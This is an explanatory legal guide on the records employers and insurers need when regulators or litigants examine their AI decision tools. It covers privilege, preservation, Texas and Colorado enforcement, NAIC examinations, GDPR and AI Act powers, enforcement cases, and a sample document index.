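Federal discovery in the United States covers relevant material that is not privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, and the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that this can include what employees tell the company's lawyers. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts. If Ms Dietz writes to the company's lawyer, "Our impact ratio is 0.78, what should we do?", the email is privileged, but the ratio and the monthly report that contains it are not, and copying the lawyer on the report does not change that.

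A second rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that a party or its lawyer prepares because they expect litigation. It does not cover routine monitoring, which the employer would do anyway, or the records that Colorado's Act requires, which exist to demonstrate compliance. Irish law also distinguishes confidential legal advice and preparation for litigation from ordinary business records, so labelling the Dublin office's data protection impact assessment "privileged" would achieve little.

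An employer can ask its lawyer to commission a separate bias analysis for advice on legal risk, and a court may well treat that analysis as privileged. If the employer then relies on it in court as proof of diligence, it usually waives the protection for related documents in the lawyer's file as well. Keeping two sets of papers is more practical. The employer keeps records of tests, corrections and approvals that it expects to produce, while the lawyer keeps the assessment of whether the employer might lose a case.

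Employees can also lose the protection by accident. Forwarding the lawyer's memo to the vendor may waive it, particularly if the vendor later blames the employer. If a manager describes the problem to a public chatbot, a court may be able to order the company to produce the conversation, since the manager was not consulting a lawyer.

Once the employer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, US law also requires it to preserve the relevant records, whether or not they help its case. Suppose a rejected applicant in Denver writes on 1 March 2027 that she intends to sue, and the database automatically deletes interview recordings after 90 days. The employer has to switch off that deletion for her file the same week. If the recording is lost and can't be replaced, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to her case. If the court finds the employer meant to deprive her of the recording,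 it can tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavourable to the employer.

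## What regulators ask for in an inspection

A regulator can often start by requesting oversight records in a letter, whereas the families suing UnitedHealth needed a judge's order to see the insurer's. State attorneys general, insurance examiners and EU data protection authorities can all demand documents before anyone has proved a breach. They usually begin with general questions, move on to individual cases, and then close the inquiry, order a correction or seek a penalty.

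| Authority and law | Status in early December 2026 | Time to correct | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Attorney General, AI law | In force since January 2026 | 60 days | $12,000 for each violation a company could have cured, $200,000 for each it couldn't, $40,000 a day if it continues |
| Colorado Attorney General, ADMT Act | Starts 1 January 2027, though a court order holds back enforcement | 60 days, with exceptions, until 2030 | $20,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the victim is 60 or older |
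| State insurance regulators, existing insurance law | About half the states have adopted the model bulletin on AI | Varies by state | Varies by state |
| EU data protection authorities, GDPR | In force since 2018 | No fixed period | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU market surveillance authorities, AI Act | Bans apply now; deployers' duties for hiring tools start in December 2027 | At most 15 working days for a system that presents a risk | €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching deployers' duties, €35 million or 7% for a banned use |

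### The first letter

Colorado's 60 days start when the company receives the notice, and Texas's start when the Attorney General provides it. If the notice sits unopened in a general mailbox for 16 days, the company may have only 44 days left. The company should decide in advance who opens such notices, who answers them and who suspends automatic deletion of the relevant records.

Even an informal questionnaire can lead to an inspection. In *What To Do If You Receive A NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner advises insurers to treat a request to join a pilot programme as an early examination inquiry. Participation could be mandatory in some states, and the firm notes that the regulators were relying on their examination powers to keep the answers confidential. A company should therefore ask which power the regulator is using before it sends trade secrets.

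### Texas's eight items

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* lists what the Attorney General may request once someone complains through his website. According to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*, a single complaint is enough, and he does not have to establish reasonable suspicion first. The employer in the example has no Texas office, but the law also covers companies whose products Texans use. Suppose it sells clothes there, and a customer in Houston complains that its refund agent pays people with Spanish names less. The employer could answer mostly from the agent's file:

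| What the Attorney General may request | What the employer can send |
|---|---|
| The system's purpose, intended use, context and benefits | The launch approval |
| The type of data used to program or train it | Nothing, unless the vendor has supplied a description |
| The categories of input data | The permission list: messages, orders and delivery records |
| Its outputs | The permission list: payments, proposals and replies |
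| Any metrics used to evaluate its performance | The test report: one error in 473 refunds |
| Any known limitations | The same report, which included few large refunds |
| Monitoring and safeguards, including the deployer's oversight process | Weekly samples, approval rules, the stop procedure and the drill |
| Other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation | Individual refunds, including the €340 one that a person approved in three seconds |

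A company can answer the first seven items without producing records of individual decisions, since the law mostly asks for "high-level" descriptions. The eighth item lets the Attorney General check those descriptions against actual cases. Texas does not require private companies to have a human overseer, so a company could lawfully answer that it has none, though that answer would not help it much if the complaint turned out to be true.

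Because the law bans only intentional discrimination, the investigator would want to know whether a manager had seen the gap in the weekly samples and changed nothing.

A rejected job applicant may be unable to start such an inquiry because the complaint form is for consumers, a term that excludes people acting in an employment context. The ban on discrimination protects applicants too. Separately, Texas's privacy law lets the Attorney General demand any data protection assessment relevant to an investigation (Texas Legislature, *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.153*, 2023).

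If the Attorney General concludes that a company has broken the AI law, he must tell it which provisions it breached. He can't sue if, within 60 days, the company corrects the problem, changes its internal policies where necessary to prevent a repeat, and sends a written statement with supporting documents. A company that breaks the promises in its statement faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000. If a court has found a violation and the Attorney General recommends further action, a state licensing agency can also fine a company or professional it licenses up to $100,000 and suspend the licence.

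Texas law also protects companies that find their own mistakes. A defendant is not liable if it discovered the violation through testing or feedback from others. It is also not liable if it discovered the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. This removes one reason not to test. Colorado has no equivalent defence.

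### Colorado's notice and penalties

Colorado's ADMT Act has no list like Texas's, but the Attorney General can use general consumer protection powers to demand written answers under oath, question people and examine records. The most predictable request is for the specific evidence behind any refusal of human review.

The 60-day cure period is little use for some violations. An employer can send a late explanation of a rejection, but it can't go back and tell an applicant about the tool before the decision was made. The statute does not specify how to prove a cure, so a Colorado company could sensibly follow Texas's model and send a written statement, the supporting documents and the new policy.

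The Attorney General also need not offer the employer a cure period for knowing or repeated violations. Suppose the employer's June report shows that its software failed to send 200 explanations. If Ms Dietz sends them that week, the employer has a good case for leniency. If she reads the report and does nothing until October, the employer has a record of a knowing violation. When a violation only comes to light during a lawsuit, the court may still reduce the penalty if the company cures it within 60 days of written notice.

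The ADMT Act sets no penalty amount. The maximum of $20,000 per violation comes from the state's consumer protection law, which counts each affected person as a separate violation, so the theoretical maximum for 200 missing explanations is $4 million. From January 2028, the Attorney General must report each year how many actions he has brought and how many cure periods companies failed to meet, according to the Colorado General Assembly. Those figures will be the first good indication of how actively the state enforces the Act.

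### What insurance examiners ask for

Insurance examiners have the most detailed request list. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US states coordinate insurance regulation, adopted a model bulletin in 2023. According to Mondaq's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus* (2026), the bulletin clarifies that existing insurance law applies to AI and sets expectations for governance, documentation, testing and vendor oversight. It applies only in states that have adopted it, roughly half according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*.

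The NAIC has also written an evaluation tool for examiners, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states, including Colorado and California, tested it in 2026. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that some used it in scheduled examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. The NAIC planned to adopt version 7.0 at its meeting on 14–17 November. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (18 November 2026) still describes adoption as planned, so an insurer should ask its regulator which version applies.

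An earlier draft, NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, shows how an examination proceeds. In Exhibit A, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each part of its business, how many are recent and how many models directly affect consumers. If the answers show little risk, the examiner may stop there. Exhibit B covers governance, including who maintains the AI programme, what the board receives, how staff are trained and how the insurer tracks complaints. Exhibit C covers individual high-risk models, starting with the name and version number, and Exhibit D covers their data.

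For systems that directly affect consumers, Exhibit B asks whether a person is involved, whether volumes are high, how the insurer finds and resolves errors, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The last question is useful because it is hard to make the answer look better than it is. For example, an insurer that still handles 100,000 claims a year but has cut its reviewers from 40 to 25 has raised each reviewer's load from 2,500 claims to 4,000, and the examiner can work out how much time that leaves for each claim.

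Version 7.0 adds guidance on human reviewers. Examiners should consider reviewers' qualifications, whether they have real authority to change a decision, and whether they do so and record it. Examiners should also consider whether the insurer can show that the review works, for instance through override and escalation rates. An override rate is weak evidence by itself, so an insurer should also send the results of any test with planted errors.

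Examiners will also request documents that corroborate what managers tell them. However, the version 7.0 checklist no longer includes a request for a detailed list of experts, and insurers can give a contact, function or team instead. This saves insurers some work but makes it easier for them to answer a question about responsibility without naming anyone. The longer, narrative version of the exhibit still includes the request for the list.

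The supplement creates no new duties or penalties. An examiner who finds an empty review process has to rely on existing law, such as a state's ban on unfair claims practices.

In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released an AI examination framework with scoping questions and document lists, according to Legal 500's *CSBS Releases AI Supervisory Framework For Regulated Financial Institutions* (2026). National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026) reports that Alabama will use the framework from 2027 but considers it neither a new requirement nor a mandatory checklist.

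### What EU authorities can require

Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can audit a company, get access to its premises and equipment, and order it to provide any information the authority needs. Suppose a rejected applicant complains to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2027 that software decided her case. The Commission would probably ask the Dublin office for its DPIA and its record of processing, a register the GDPR requires of most employers. It could then ask for her application, her score and proof that a recruiter took a real part in the decision.

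Besides fining the employer, the Commission could order it to change the process or stop using the tool. This office could manage without the tool because its recruiters have time to read every file. A missing DPIA can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover. The higher maximum of €20 million or 4 per cent applies to unlawful automated decisions and to refusing the authority access. The GDPR has no cure period, but authorities must consider a company's efforts to limit the damage when they set a fine.

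Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities can demand documents, inspect premises without notice and open investigations on their own initiative. They can also obtain training data from a provider and, under strict conditions, its source code. A deployer must cooperate, and can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover for supplying incorrect or misleading information. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, can access documents that the Act requires.

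If an authority finds that a system presents a risk and breaks the rules, it can set a deadline of no more than 15 working days for correcting the system. A deployer can rarely get a vendor to repair a model that fast, so it would usually have to switch the tool off. The Act's fines for breaching deployers' duties cover oversight, monitoring and logs under Article 26 but not the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27, so the penalty for a missing assessment depends on national law.

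When Sharma, the consultant who assesses deployers, asks compliance teams whether they could produce, by the following week, an internal record of how they use each high-risk system, the answer is usually no. He finds that teams offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they need to document a named reviewer, that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention and what happened. They often fall silent when he asks at what point they would suspend a system.

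### What regulators found lacking

The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them or call the police. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that the system produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in areas where most residents were Black or Asian. The system generated more than 900 alerts for one person in under a week, at more than 130 stores across the country.

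People received every one of those alerts, so Rite Aid could have described the system as supervised. The FTC objected that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before use, tracked false matches afterwards or properly trained its staff, and that it had used poor-quality images. Counting alerts per person would have shown on the first day that one customer's matches could not all be correct.

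The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years, and required it to delete the images and the algorithms built from them. If it later used another automated biometric security system, it would need:

- a written assessment of the risks before use and at least once a year
- a qualified employee responsible for the programme, with reports to the board
- tests of accuracy, including for different groups of people
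- staff training, and notices and a complaints process for customers
- an end to the system's use if it could not control the risks

The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that the student lender Earnest had not tested its lending models for discriminatory effects. She said that one model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at the applicant's college, and that a separate rule automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle, and no court ruled on the claims.

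The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had trained its model on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its own staff. Such decisions look like evidence of human judgement, so this defect is easy to miss. If the employer's vendor trained a tool on four recruiters' unexplained rejections, the tool would repeat their habits, and their later agreement with its scores would be weak evidence of oversight. The settlement requires Earnest to keep written policies for its models, have a team oversee them, carry out risk assessments, test regularly for discrimination, and report to the Attorney General on its compliance.

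Rite Aid and Earnest had staff in the process but, according to the regulators, did not check what the software did. The Dutch regulator fined Uber in August 2026 over automated suspensions in which it found no human intervention.

### New York City's unchecked audits

New York City's experience suggests that regulators do not usually find such problems. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of hiring tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

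Two reviews of the same companies reached very different results. The 17 are potential breaches, and one company may account for more than one, so the figures do not show that half of the companies broke the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the audit's description of enforcement as "ineffective". The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office.

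Complaints are rare because applicants often don't know there is anything to complain about when an employer doesn't disclose its tool or post an audit, according to 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the Comptroller's summary. An earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Outsiders couldn't tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer may decide for itself that its tool falls outside the rules.

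Penalties in New York City are also low, at up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, though each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has committed to adopting most of them. Until it does, an employer that considered only the chance of an inspection would have little reason to comply. It should give more weight to applicants' lawyers, who can look for a published audit as easily as an inspector can.

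### An index to the hiring file

The index below shows the employer's file on 1 August 2027, seven months after launch. "Required" means that a law in at least one of the employer's three locations requires the document or the action it proves. The case-level entries are about the payroll applicant.

| Likely question | Document | Date | Owner | Required or prudent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which AI tools do you use? | Inventory with approved uses; record of processing for Dublin | 1 July 2027 | Carol Dietz | Record required by the GDPR; inventory prudent |
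| Why does this law cover the tool, or not? | Coverage note for each office | 14 September 2026 | Carol Dietz | Prudent |
| What did you assess before use in Dublin? | DPIA, with the data protection officer's advice | 28 September 2026; reviewed 14 June 2027 | Carol Dietz | Required |
| What did you assess in Sacramento? | Risk assessment | 18 December 2026; reviewed 14 June 2027 | Carol Dietz | Required if the tool is ADMT there or the office processes sensitive data |
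| What do you know about how it works? | Vendor's instructions and changelogs | 2 November 2026 and 1 May 2027 | Neil Haddad | Version records required in Colorado |
| Did you test for bias, and what did you change? | Test results and launch approval | 5 October and 2 November 2026 | Carol Dietz | Prudent |
| Who could overrule or stop the tool? | Mandates | 4 January and 2 June 2027 | Carol Dietz | Designated reviewer required in Colorado; written mandate prudent |
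| How were they trained? | Training record for version 4.2 | 1 December 2026 | Carol Dietz | Training required for Colorado reviewers |
| How did applicants learn of the tool? | Dated copies of the website and job-board notices | 31 December 2026 | Neil Haddad | Required in Colorado |
| What did you tell this applicant? | Explanation, with proof of sending | 12 February 2027 | Neil Haddad | Required in Colorado |
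| Did a person read her application? | Application, score and recruiter's reasons | 15 January 2027 | Neil Haddad | Application and score required; reasons prudent |
| What happened when she asked for a review? | Review record | 10 March 2027 | Joan Pruitt | Required in Colorado |
| Do your recruiters catch errors? | Report on planted errors | 31 July 2027 | Carol Dietz | Prudent |
| What has changed since launch? | Version register and monthly figures | Last entry 1 July 2027 | Carol Dietz | Version records required in Colorado; monthly figures prudent |
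| Can you stop it? | Note of the stop drill | 20 January 2027 | Joan Pruitt | Prudent |
| When would you suspend it, and whom would you tell? | None | None | Nobody | Prudent now; AI Act duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |

Writing the index has exposed two gaps. The employer has no incident procedure, so if the tool began rejecting everyone over 55 in Dublin, staff would have to work out that day whom to call. The employer's training record stops at version 4.2, although Ms Pruitt's mandate of 2 June covers version 4.3. An hour's training on the new version would close the training gap from then on, but the record should show the date the training actually took place.

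The table lists the recruiter's reasons as prudent, not required, but an employer needs them, or something equally specific, to rebut Colorado's presumption of material influence. Bias tests and reports to senior management are also optional for most private employers, but Rite Aid and Earnest had to accept them as conditions of a settlement.

If the employer opened a New York City office and used the tool in a way the city's rules cover, it would need to add two entries, the published audit summary and the notice to candidates. According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, the notice must include the qualifications the tool assesses, the data it uses and how to request an alternative process.

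An index is useful only if people can find the documents it lists. The employer can test this by having someone outside recruitment pick a rejected applicant at random and ask for every document on her case, with Sharma's week as the limit. The test could reveal, before the Attorney General asks for the documents, that nobody else can open the folder with the notices when Mr Haddad is on holiday.
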